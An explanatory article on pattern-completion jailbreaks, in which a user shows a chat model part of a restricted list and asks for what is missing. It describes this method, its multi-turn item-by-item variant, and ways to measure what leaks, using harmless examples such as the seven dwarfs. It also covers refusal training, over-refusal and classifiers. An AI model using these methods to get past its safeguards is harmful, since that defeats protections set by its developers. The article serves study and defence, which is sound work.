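# Pattern-completion jailbreaks: how asking what is missing from a partial list can get past refusal training

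## How chat models learn to continue text and to refuse

A pattern-completion jailbreak is a request that shows a chat model part of a restricted set of items and gets it to supply the rest, when it would have refused a direct request for the same thing. Developers train chat models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to decline certain requests, such as those for help with breaking into computers. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request that gets around this training or other safeguards. The pattern-completion kind is of interest because chat models work by continuing text, and a list with a gap in it has an obvious continuation.

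### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(token i | text) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Take the words "She spread butter on the". A model might give these probabilities for what comes next (the numbers are made up for illustration):

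| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| toast | 0.55 |
| bread | 0.30 |
| table | 0.02 |
| all other tokens together | 0.13 |

The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities at each step. If "toast" has probability 0.55 and "and" follows it with probability 0.20, then "toast and" has probability 0.55 × 0.20 = 0.11. The software usually picks tokens at random, weighted by their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

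The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run the model over an enormous amount of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine the scores. Each adjustment is meant to lower a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the next token in the example was "bread", the loss is −ln 0.30, or about 1.20, and the adjustment raises the probability of "bread" and lowers the combined probability of all other tokens. Nothing in this procedure marks a continuation as permitted or forbidden. It trains the model to predict what text is likely to come next, and the model has to learn a great deal about the world to do this well.

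### From text predictor to assistant

A base model, which has been pretrained but not trained further, often continues a question instead of answering it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train models after pretraining, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because a question is often followed by similar ones. In a real example he prints, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, continued a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006 with the right name, then went on to the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave the name and the dates of the two terms and stopped.

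The first step in that further training is instruction tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers, put markers around each turn to show who is speaking, and carry on training. As Lambert explains, the loss is the same as in pretraining, but the developers count it only on the answer:

Loss = − Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

Here x is the prompt and the y's are the tokens of the answer. This training teaches the model to respond to users but not to imitate them. When a user later types a question, the software wraps it in the same markers and ends with the one that opens the assistant's turn. The answer continues that text, just as "toast" continued the sentence about butter.

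Preference training comes next, and it works on whole answers. The standard recipe goes back to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on a model called InstructGPT. After a round of tuning on demonstrations, OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which of several answers human labellers would prefer. A reward model gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula turns a difference in scores into a predicted preference:

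P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_1 − r_2)))

For example, an answer that scores two points higher than another has a predicted chance of about 88% of being preferred. In reinforcement learning, the chat model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chat model's weights to make the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable.

Developers normally add a penalty that keeps the new model from straying too far from the old one. Lambert derives what this combination would produce if the optimisation worked perfectly:

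P_new(y | x) = P_old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z

Each answer's new probability is its old probability scaled up or down according to its reward. β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

### Refusals as continuations

Refusal training uses these same tools. For instruction tuning, developers pair a request with an answer that declines it. The request might be "How can I read my flatmate's messages without her noticing?" and the answer "I can't help with reading someone's messages without their consent, but I can help you plan a conversation with her." For preference training, they need one answer that complies and one that declines, and a labeller who marks the second as better. The labeller may be a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, surveys safeguards in *Frontier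 Mitigations* (2025) and describes training on feedback that AI systems generate from a written set of principles.

Preference training changes the probabilities of a model's possible answers. Suppose that before this training a model declines a certain request 5% of the time and otherwise complies, that the reward model scores the declining answer three points higher, and that β is 0.5. By the formula above, the odds of declining rise by a factor of exp(6), roughly 400, so the model now declines about 95.5% of the time. It still complies about 4.5% of the time, and its weights still contain the knowledge that a compliant answer would draw on. These figures are invented, and real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, but "I can't help with that" is still a continuation, which training has made the likely one after requests that resemble the training examples.

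Good experimental evidence suggests that much of what safety training changes is in the first few words of a response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports a test on base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, which had no safety training. Forcing their answers to begin with a standard refusal phrase considerably narrowed the gap in harmfulness between them and their safety-trained counterparts. A base model can finish a refusal as well as any other kind of text, but it has no particular tendency to start one. The same paper compares the word-by-word probabilities of the base and safety-trained versions and finds that they differ most over the opening tokens. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) calls these openings "safety trigger tokens" and treats them as a learned shortcut that determines the direction of the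 rest of the response.

Extra training can also weaken a model's tendency to refuse. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes models given extra training to carry out tasks such as navigating websites. After this training, they gave high probability to openings that begin the task, even when it was harmful. Adding "I can't" to the start of one such model's answers restored many refusals. That model was based on Llama-3.1-8B. All of these are fairly small open models from 2023 and 2024, and developers may well have trained the largest current systems to refuse in a less shallow way.

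### Jailbreaks and success rates

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, formally define a jailbreak attack as one that replaces a prompt P, which asks for something the model has learned to avoid, with an altered prompt P′ in order to get an on-topic answer to P. One of their two explanations for why such attacks work is mismatched generalisation, where a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not cover. Anthropic, in a July 2026 post about its model Claude Fable 5, defines jailbreaks more loosely as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards", which also includes safeguards outside the model. Usage differs on whether a failed attempt counts, and Kumari, in *Explained*, a November 2026 newspaper guide to the subject, calls any attempt a jailbreak.

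Researchers summarise a batch of attempts as an attack success rate, the share that a judge counts as successful:

Attack success rate = (1/n) Σ_i J(R_i, P_i)

R_i is the model's response to attempt i, and the judge J returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for set phrases, or another language model given instructions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of these rates do not support the conclusions drawn from them. They say a comparison is fair only if the two rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each rate is a valid measurement of its own quantity. They point out that a judge flagging every response containing the word "hibiscus" would be perfectly precise but would have nothing to do with safety.

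Success rates are easy to misread because they depend on the number of tries. If a prompt succeeds on 10% of single tries, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Two teams could correctly report 10% and 65% for the same prompt and model.

The threshold for success matters at least as much, especially for answers that give only part of what the user wanted. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes two judges that would score such an answer differently. One checks only whether the response directly refuses, so it would normally count a partial answer as not refusing. The other grades responses from 1 (a direct answer) to 5 (a shutdown that blocks even safe neighbouring requests), with grade 2 for those that comply in a limited way or leave out key details. Wei and colleagues checked only whether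 the response was on topic, not whether it was accurate.

Some thresholds apply to a technique rather than a single answer. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release from a nonprofit that tests safeguards, defines a "universal jailbreak" as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models and found 448 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts exclude attacks that worked on a smaller share of requests, such as 70%.

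### Over-refusal

A model that declined every request would have an attack success rate of zero, but nobody would use it. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process". This is a routine question about stopping a computer program, but it contains the word "kill" and what looks like the name of an animal. According to the paper, when developers strengthen the training to catch more harmful prompts, refusals of these harmless lookalikes usually rise too.

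Forcing every answer to open with a refusal is a crude safeguard that also makes a model refuse more harmless requests. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) reports a test on Llama-3.1-8B in which this method scored 99.0% on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, but raised refusals on one set of harmless prompts from 10% to 29%. A high success rate alone is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard is good. Scale AI's *Fortress* benchmark pairs each of its more than a thousand expert-written adversarial prompts with a benign counterpart, and reports both a risk score and an over-refusal score.

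### Three places for a safeguard

Refusal training puts the safeguard in the model's weights. Developers can also act earlier by filtering documents on dangerous subjects out of the training data. Or they can leave the model unchanged and add a classifier, a separate model that checks the request, the answer (an output classifier) or the whole exchange and can block it. Anthropic uses classifiers together with safety training, access controls and monitoring, and most large developers combine safeguards in a similar way.

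The Frontier Model Forum gives several reasons to doubt that filtering training data is enough, though it seems the most thorough of these options because a model cannot reveal what it never learned. Much of the relevant science has ordinary uses, and removing all of it would ruin the model for medicine and security work. A user can also supply missing knowledge in the prompt. And models may reach a dangerous capability by "connecting disparate pieces of information", even when the filter has caught every explicitly problematic document. Deleting knowledge after training is difficult for a similar reason, because a model may infer the deleted information from related material that remains.

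### Why restrict facts that are partly public

Some of the information that developers restrict is already public, but scattered across many sources. The case for restricting it anyway is that a model could save someone the work of assembling it. Someone restoring an old bicycle, for example, could find every part for sale online, but a mechanic's complete and correct list of the parts that fit the frame can save weeks.

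The draft scale for rating jailbreaks in Anthropic's post measures what a jailbreak adds to the tools and information an attacker already has. It gives a lower rating to output that only an expert could sort into good and bad, because the attacker still has to supply that judgement. So a complete and correct list can be worth more than its separate entries, even if each entry is public. The scale covers only cybersecurity, so applying it to other subjects is an extrapolation, but a reasonable one.

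The same standard can also justify less restriction. One of Anthropic's hypothetical cases is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, with no other tool able to find the flaw, that would have been a severe jailbreak. Today every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero. The Frontier Model Forum's rating framework, which is open for comment until December 21, 2026, also gives a jailbreak zero for capability gain if it offers nothing beyond existing tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, although the Forum adds that a zero does not make it harmless. A model that recites a list gives the user almost nothing if any encyclopedia prints it in full, but a good deal if the user would otherwise have had to piece it together from forty sources, several of them wrong.

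## What counts as a pattern-completion jailbreak

Igor Vasiliev reported the public example of this kind of jailbreak to 0DIN (the 0Day Investigative Network), a bug-bounty programme for AI models that Mozilla founded in 2024. 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Incremental Table Completion" Tactic* describes how a user shows a model an incomplete list on a restricted subject and asks what is missing, and the model supplies it. 0DIN attributes this to models' tendency to complete patterns, even on subjects they are supposed to avoid.

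0DIN dates the disclosure to July 3, 2025, and the publication to February 10, 2026. It published the report because it had added a related automated test to two open-source scanners, NVIDIA's Garak and Microsoft's PyRIT. The report lists eight affected models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and gives test scores for seven of them. All eight are now more than a year old. 0DIN rates the severity as low but the social impact as level 3, "significant risk", and doesn't explain how the two ratings fit together.

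0DIN sorts jailbreaks into broad categories, then strategies, then techniques. It filed Vasiliev's jailbreak under rhetoric, then persuasion and manipulation, then "escalating", which means starting with a simple request and gradually asking for more. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the same classification, but its entry repeats 0DIN's description word for word, so it isn't independent support for the classification.

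### Four conditions

Neither entry defines the general kind of jailbreak that Vasiliev found. A workable definition has four conditions:

1. The user supplies part of a set.
2. The set's subject is restricted.
3. The request asks for the remainder.
4. The model would refuse a direct request for the same content.

Suppose a company that runs pub quizzes gives contestants a chat model it has trained not to reveal the answers. One question asks for the names of Disney's seven dwarfs, and the model refuses when asked for them. A contestant who remembers Doc, Grumpy, Happy and Sleepy types in those four names, asks who else belongs with them, and gets Bashful, Dopey and Sneezy. This exchange meets all four conditions.

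Let S be the full set of seven names, K the four that the contestant supplied, and A the names in the answer. The net disclosure, meaning the restricted information that the user had not already supplied, is then

Net disclosure = (A ∩ S) \ K

or the correct names in the answer minus those the contestant typed in. Here it is three names, and it would still be three if the model repeated the whole list of seven. The definition sets no minimum for K. A contestant who supplies one name can gain up to six, and one who supplies six can gain only one.

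The user must supply part of the list, because otherwise the definition would cover every trick for getting a list out of a model.

The subject of the set must be restricted, because otherwise the definition would cover many ordinary requests, such as listing what you have packed for a camping trip and asking what you have forgotten. The individual members do not have to be restricted. "Happy" and "Sleepy" are everyday words, and the quiz model does not need to avoid either of them alone. Developers restrict different subjects, so the same request can be a jailbreak of one model and a normal question to another.

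The request also has to ask for the rest of the set. If the contestant typed in the four names and asked which dwarf wears glasses, the request would show part of a restricted set, but a good answer would add no new names. Without this condition, the definition would include any request to translate a passage on a restricted subject.

The last condition, that the model would refuse a direct request, is the hardest to check. If the quiz model gives all seven names to anyone who asks, the partial list has not bypassed a refusal. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, includes this condition in its formal definition. The judge compares the response with the original prompt, which the model would normally refuse, and never receives the altered version. This works well for partial lists, because a judge given only four names and a question might classify the exchange as a harmless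 puzzle.

Models choose their words partly at random, so "would refuse" has to mean "refuses at some rate", and that rate is rarely 100% for direct requests. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The increase of 7.57 percentage points is the best estimate of what the jailbreaks added, and attributing the full 18.65% to them would more than double that estimate. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses to the rewritten requests than to the plain ones.

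0DIN applies a similar condition to its bounties. According to 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly*, a jailbreak in one test category qualifies only if it works on at least one model other than Grok, Mistral, Command R or any model from China, because 0DIN considers those models too permissive in that category. But 0DIN's page on Vasiliev's jailbreak has no results for direct requests, so it doesn't show that every model it names would have refused them.

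The definition does not require every feature of the public case. The list need not be a table, the exchange can be a single turn, and the user may name the subject. A user who writes "these are four of the seven dwarfs" has named the subject, but the request still counts if the model would refuse to name the dwarfs when asked directly. Leaving the subject unnamed may well make refusal less likely, but that needs to be tested and is not part of the definition.

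### Similar jailbreaks

Researchers have separately tested prompts that ask a model to continue an unfinished sentence. These prompts also present the task as filling a gap, but the user supplies the start of a statement rather than members of a set, so there is no fixed set of missing items to count.

In a pattern-completion jailbreak, the user's turn contains a partial list, and the model chooses the first words of its answer. This differs from jailbreaks in which the user writes those first words for the model, since they are the part of the answer that safety training affects most.

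The items in a partial list can be in plain, correctly spelled English, whereas some other jailbreaks use methods like misspellings or a cipher to hide words that might set off a refusal.

Role-play gives the model a character who supposedly has different rules. A partial list needs no character.

When splitting a task into unrelated questions works, it is because the model doesn't see how the pieces fit together. But the model has to see that connection to work out what is missing from a partial list.

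A prompt can mix several of these. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) assigns each prompt to one category by its dominant mechanism. Its four top-level families are perturbation (changes to the wording), encoding abuse, overt carriers (such as role-play and direct orders to ignore the rules), and composition and ordering. A partial list probably belongs in the last family, which covers how the parts of a prompt are arranged. A list laid out as a table could also count as a structured wrapper, which the paper puts under encoding abuse, but the layout is incidental if the same items would work as well on a single line. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) already treats completion as a separate kind, testing document- and code-completion formats alongside role-play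 and encodings.

### Persuasion or pattern completion?

0DIN's label implies that the user talks the model into answering, but 0DIN explains the jailbreak as the model completing patterns.

According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Taxonomy*, the labels come from *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), a study based on interviews with 28 people about how they attacked language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, and yielded 35 techniques. In the paper, "escalating" means getting the model to go along with something small and then asking for slightly more in each turn. One interviewee would start by asking how to get more paper clips, then a thousand tons, then a million, and continue until the model explained how to turn all the matter on Earth into paper clips.

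Vasiliev's jailbreak, as 0DIN summarises it, consists of one list and one question. The word "incremental" in its title suggests that the table may grow over several turns, which would involve some escalation. But the escalation would describe the order of the requests and wouldn't explain why the model answers any one of them.

The persuasion label fits no better. *JailBound* (2026) defines persuasion attacks as those that use psychological triggers, such as authority or reverse psychology, to convince the model that a harmful answer is necessary or in line with its goals. A partial list contains no such argument. The best case for the label is that a list of correct items may suggest the user is an expert with a legitimate reason to ask, which would be a kind of implicit appeal to authority. 0DIN's page has no evidence against this explanation, but 0DIN doesn't propose it.

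A technique in the original paper comes closer. Inie and colleagues use "give examples" to mean supplying some examples and having the model continue with them, which is nearly list completion. 0DIN's *Give Examples* means asking the model to provide examples, so it no longer includes the sense that would have suited Vasiliev's jailbreak.

Two other labels partly fit. 0DIN's *Persuasion and Manipulation* defines "surprise attack" as avoiding terms that might trigger a safeguard, which applies when the user leaves the subject unnamed. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Taxonomy Reference Tool* includes "re-storying", which means continuing a narrative so that it serves a new purpose. Re-storying involves continuation, but it requires a story. 0DIN may have had no suitable category.

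The explanation fits the definition much better than the label does, because a user who supplies part of a set and asks for the rest creates a pattern to complete without using persuasion. The explanation is still a hypothesis, because a report that models completed a list does not show why they did.

### Hard cases

A safety officer gives a model a list of what is in a storeroom and asks which hazardous materials are missing from the inventory. Her request is a jailbreak only if the model would refuse to tell her which materials the inventory should include when asked directly. It would probably answer, since that is a routine question about regulations. If it would refuse, her request counts as a jailbreak however good her reasons are, though the refusal itself may be a mistake.

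Asking a model to fill in the blanks in a table of rivers and their lengths is not a pattern-completion jailbreak. A half-finished table from a computer security course is harder to classify, because the course may cover material that developers restrict. It makes sense to judge each blank separately. A model that would explain the purpose of a firewall to anyone reveals nothing extra by writing it in a table, but the same table may have another row that the model would refuse to discuss.

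A contestant in the pub quiz could type in seven names, with "Wheezy" in place of Sneezy, and ask the model to correct any mistakes. This request counts even though a list of seven appears to leave no remainder, because only six of the names belong to the set and a correction supplies the seventh. The net disclosure is one name. If the model replies only that "Wheezy" is wrong, the formula gives zero because the reply supplies no new name, but the contestant still learns that the other six are probably right. Counting items is a convenient measure of disclosure, but it misses this kind of confirmation.

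The dwarfs' names are public, and a contestant could find them on a phone in seconds. The request is still a jailbreak, because the second condition depends on whether the developer restricts the information, not whether it is secret. Public availability matters only for judging how much harm the answer could do.

Finally, suppose the model answers with Bashful, Dopey and "Lumpy". The jailbreak has partly succeeded, because the model has not refused and two of the three names are right. If all three were wrong, the attempt would have got past the refusal but disclosed nothing. That would still count as a success under Wei and colleagues' on-topic check. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a successful answer must be highly relevant and give detailed, accurate guidance. It has separate categories for answers unrelated to the goal and for those that contain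 only fragments.

The stricter standard suits lists better because a pattern-completion jailbreak, by definition, gets the model to supply the rest of the set, and invented items aren't in the set. It also makes testing harder, because the judge needs a correct copy of the full list. A user without that list may not be able to tell that an item is invented, such as "Lumpy" in a list of the seven dwarfs.

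### Does intent matter?

Some definitions of a jailbreak include the user's intent. In their taxonomy paper, Maple and colleagues define one as a prompt "intended to circumvent safety constraints". The *LLM Jailbreak* entry in MITRE D3FEND, a catalogue of cyber defences, begins with "adversaries" who want outputs the model is meant to withhold.

There are good reasons to exclude accidents. The safety officer who runs into a badly drawn restriction has not attacked anything, and a company that records her request as an attack might suspend her account. Counting accidents would also exaggerate the number of attackers, and the word "jailbreak" normally suggests a deliberate attempt to escape.

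The main argument against including intent is that the model and the judge receive only the text. An officer and a thief can send the same list and get the same answer. Maple and colleagues take the same approach in their taxonomy, which sorts prompts by observable properties and not by what the attacker wanted. Their later benchmark builds on a safety assessment that judges the response and not the user's intent.

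A definition that required malice would be even worse, because it would leave out most of the jailbreaks that researchers have published. Inie and colleagues describe the attacks in their study as non-malicious, with curiosity and fun among the main motives, and Vasiliev took his finding to a bug-bounty programme. Requiring only an intent to get around the safeguard would keep these cases but still leave out the officer's request, even though it exposes the same weakness as a deliberate one.

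The people Inie and colleagues interviewed thought intent was often, but not always, relevant to how bad an outcome was. Someone who spends twenty turns goading a model into a rude reply has little reason to be shocked by it. But a model revealing sensitive information after twenty turns is still a serious risk, because nobody knows how many turns the next leak will take.

It makes sense to leave the user's intent out of the definition, because the harm from completing a partial list usually depends on the information in the answer. The definition still has to include the developer's intent, because someone has to decide which subjects are restricted. A company deciding whether to suspend a user should consider what that user was trying to do, which normally requires evidence beyond the list, such as the rest of the conversation.

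## How a model works out what is missing from a list

A model given the names Doc, Grumpy, Happy and Sleepy has to find three more that aren't in the prompt. 0DIN's explanation is that models tend to complete patterns, but this doesn't explain how the model finds the missing names. One natural account is that it infers the unnamed category the items share, then names other members. Researchers had worked out the mathematics of this kind of inference, for human learners and search tools, well before chat models existed.

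### Guessing the category

Suppose someone writes "flour, water, salt" and asks what is missing. The answer depends on what the list is for, and the formula for weighing up the possibilities is

P(x | list) = Σ_c P(x | c, list) × P(c | list)

Here x is a possible missing item and c is a possible category. P(c | list) is the probability that the list comes from category c, and P(x | c, list) is the probability that x is the missing item if the list comes from c.

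This example compares three candidate categories, assumed to be equally likely at the start. Bread has four ingredients: flour, water, salt and yeast. Fresh pasta has five, with eggs and olive oil instead of yeast. A list of twenty pantry staples includes flour, water, salt, yeast and olive oil, but no eggs. The example also assumes that the writer picked each item at random from the full category, with repeats allowed. If the category is bread, each ingredient had a 1 in 4 chance of being picked each time, so the chance of picking the three listed items in this order is (1/4)^3, or 1/64.

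Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, turns these chances into probabilities for the categories:

P(c | list) = P(list | c) × P(c) / Σ_k P(list | k) × P(k)

| Category | Number of items | Chance of producing the list | Probability given the list | Probability once yeast is added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 4 | 1/64 | 0.658 | 0.998 |
| Fresh pasta | 5 | 1/125 | 0.337 | 0 |
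| Pantry staples | 20 | 1/8,000 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

If the category is bread, only yeast is missing. If it is pasta, the missing item could be eggs or olive oil, and if it is pantry staples, it could be any of 17 things. The probability of yeast is therefore 0.658 × 1 + 0.337 × 0 + 0.005 × 1/17, or about 0.66, compared with about 0.17 each for eggs and olive oil. Assuming no repeats would make little difference, since bread's probability would be about 0.71 and yeast would still be the most likely.

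The pantry list and the bread recipe both contain all three items, but someone picking three of the twenty staples at random would be unlikely to pick three bread ingredients. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*. Among the categories that fit a list, smaller ones make the list more probable than larger ones do, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of items.

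He tested the idea on eight people with a number game. They saw one or more numbers under 100 that satisfied an unknown rule, and rated how likely other numbers were to satisfy it. After seeing only the number 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two close to 1 and everything else close to 0, although the rule "even numbers" also fits. There are 7 powers of two up to 100 and 50 even numbers, so by the size principle one example favours powers of two by about 7 to 1, and four examples by about 2,600 to 1.

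Some lists don't single out a category. The numbers 16, 23, 19 and 20 fit many overlapping ranges of similar size, and people's ratings fell off gradually with distance from the examples. Tenenbaum's model, which averages over 5,083 candidate categories, reproduced both patterns and fitted the ratings with an R² of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect fit. A version that always chose the smallest fitting category scored only 0.47. His model predicts whether each item belongs to the category, so several items can all score close to 1, whereas a language model's probabilities for yeast, eggs and the other possible answers have to add up to 1.

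Ghahramani and Heller, in *Bayesian Sets*, applied similar mathematics to a program that completes sets. Their inspiration was Google Sets, a tool that responded to "Jesus" and "Darwin" with the names of other Cambridge colleges. An item's companions determine which of its features matter. "Bush", "Nixon" and "Reagan" suggest Republican presidents, but "Bush", "Putin" and "Blair" suggested the world leaders of the day. The program ranks each candidate by

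Score(x) = P(x | list) / P(x)

The division stops common items from ranking near the top for every list. A language model's next-token probabilities have no such correction, so the model may rank common items above rarer ones that fit better.

Given "warrior" and "soldier", the program used data from an encyclopedia to return words such as "mercenary", "cavalry" and "brigade". Thirty people compared its results with Google's on six queries, and more than 80% preferred the program's on each one. The program can't detect when a set is complete, which Ghahramani and Heller leave as an open problem. A chat model also has to determine whether a set is complete when a user asks what is missing without saying how many items there are.

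### How each answer becomes evidence for the next

If the model answers "yeast" and the user accepts it, yeast becomes the fourth item on the list. That rules out pasta, which contains no yeast. The pantry list does contain yeast, but it becomes even less likely compared with bread because it is much larger. Bread's probability rises to about 0.998.

This makes the next question easier. If the user had started by asking how long to leave the dough, the model would have had to choose between a short rest for pasta and a longer rise for bread, but now there is hardly any doubt. Mistakes carry forward in the same way. If the model had suggested eggs and the user had accepted them, pasta would be the only category left, and all the later answers would be about it.

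The software adds every answer to the text that the model continues, so an unconfirmed guess can influence what the model writes next, even though it isn't strictly evidence.

A user can therefore obtain a restricted set one item at a time, with each item looking harmless by itself. Cumulative disclosure is the total restricted information that the model gives over a whole conversation. For a set S, it is

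Cumulative disclosure = ((A_1 ∪ A_2 ∪ … ∪ A_T) ∩ S) \ K

where A_1 to A_T are the items in each of T answers and K contains those the user supplied from their own knowledge. Items that the user merely repeats back to the model do not join K. If the pub quiz contestant asks for one more dwarf at a time, she gets "Bashful", then "Dopey", then "Sneezy". The net disclosure is one name per answer, but the cumulative disclosure is three, the same as if she had asked for all of them at once. A safeguard that checks each answer separately would find one everyday word each time, which is a reason to check whole conversations.

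Counting items misses confirmations like the one about "Wheezy". Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose a measure based on the user's beliefs instead. They call it impermissible information leakage:

Leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

The p's are the probabilities that the user assigns to the correct answer before and after the exchange. Suppose the contestant was 70% sure that Doc was one of the seven, and became 95% sure when the model rejected only "Wheezy". The leakage is then 0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.70), or about 0.29, although the net disclosure is zero.

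The factor at the front gives more weight to users who end up confident. Going from 10% to 90% sure counts as 1.98, while going from 0.1% to 0.9% sure counts as 0.02, even though both are ninefold increases. This seems right for safety, because a user who is only 0.9% sure of an answer can do little with it.

The paper also reports that individually innocuous answers can together reveal restricted information, and it proves a limit on how fast this adds up. Suppose a safeguard keeps the expected leakage from any single answer below ε, and has no memory of earlier exchanges. Then

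Expected leakage from k answers ≤ kε + terms for dependence between the answers

The extra terms are zero if, for example, the answers are independent of one another given what the user believed at the start. In that case, ten answers that each meet a strict limit of 0.05 could still leak up to 0.5 in total. When answers build on one another, the extra terms may not be zero, and the total could be higher than the simple sum.

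The measure's main weakness is that nobody can look up what a user believed beforehand. Glukhov and colleagues used a second language model as a stand-in for the user and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the answers to multiple-choice questions. This makes the measure practical for a laboratory test but not for a live conversation with a stranger.

### Learning to infer categories from text

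*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) suggests how a language model could learn something like the category formula without anyone programming it in. Most documents stay on one subject, so a model that infers the subject from the first few sentences will predict the rest better. For example, the beginning of a recipe gives strong clues about the remaining ingredients.

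They use this to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gave the highest probability to "Polish". They argue that the model infers the concept the examples share and uses it to continue the text. Their central equation is the formula for a missing item with an integral in place of the sum.

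Xie and colleagues prove that this works for an idealised model that has learned the patterns in its training text perfectly. As the number of examples grows, the probability of each wrong concept shrinks exponentially relative to the right one, as long as the concepts are different enough. Similarly, each ingredient makes the pantry list five times less probable relative to bread.

They also trained small models on artificial text generated from five hidden concepts. The models became more accurate as the prompt included more examples. This ability did not develop when the training text came from a single concept or consisted of random sequences, and it failed for concepts absent from training. If large models have the same limitation, they can complete a list only if they learned its category, or something close to it, from their training text. Because the models were tiny and the text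 was artificial, the results show that the explanation is possible, but not that it is true of chat models.

### Do language models follow the formula?

Commercial models only roughly follow the principle of favouring the smallest category that fits a list. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on the number game and a version with cities. In the city version, Austin, Dallas and Houston could be a list of US cities, but most people would guess cities in Texas. With a simple prompt, the models showed no strong tendency to favour the smallest category as the list grew.

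A lack of knowledge apparently did not cause this. The researchers tested the models' knowledge of the numbers and cities and found no relation between it and the models' sensitivity to small categories. When the prompt stated the properties of each number, GPT-4o's answers in the number game matched people's almost perfectly. A model can evidently have information about which categories an item belongs to without using it in its answer.

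Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, had more success with o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. Given a single number, it rarely accepted any other. Given four, its answers matched the Bayesian model's about as closely as people's did. Its behaviour best matched a simpler strategy of choosing the category that makes the list most probable, without weighing prior probabilities. Given flour, water and salt, a model using this strategy would choose bread outright and still answer yeast.

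Both papers tested models that are now well out of date. They also used yes-or-no questions about whether an item belonged. These are easier to score than an open request for whatever is missing, but they are not quite the same task.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, where they conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. When the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian learner's predictions must have the martingale property, which means that the learner can't expect its own future guesses to move its beliefs in a particular direction. Adding yeast to the list raises the probability of bread and adding eggs lowers it to zero, but the average over every possible next item, weighted by its probability, is still exactly 0.658. Falck and colleagues found violations of this property in language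 models.

The order of the items can matter too. In the formula, "salt, flour, water" is the same evidence as "flour, water, salt", but Xie and colleagues found that rearranging the same four examples changed one small model's accuracy by 10–40%. Ordinary text has an order, and a model that predicts text should take it into account, so this result is less of a problem for the formula than it sounds. Still, a model may treat a list as a sequence of words and not purely as a set.

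Tenenbaum suggested treating his theory as a "computational-level account", which describes what a learner works out but not the steps it uses. The formula is best understood the same way here. It explains why a few well-chosen items can point to a single subject, and it gives a reasonable first guess at what a model will answer. But there is fairly strong evidence that it doesn't literally describe what happens inside a model.

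### Copying and association

Researchers have looked at attention heads to find out how models work out what is missing from a list. Nearly all chat models are transformers, a type of neural network in which attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one.

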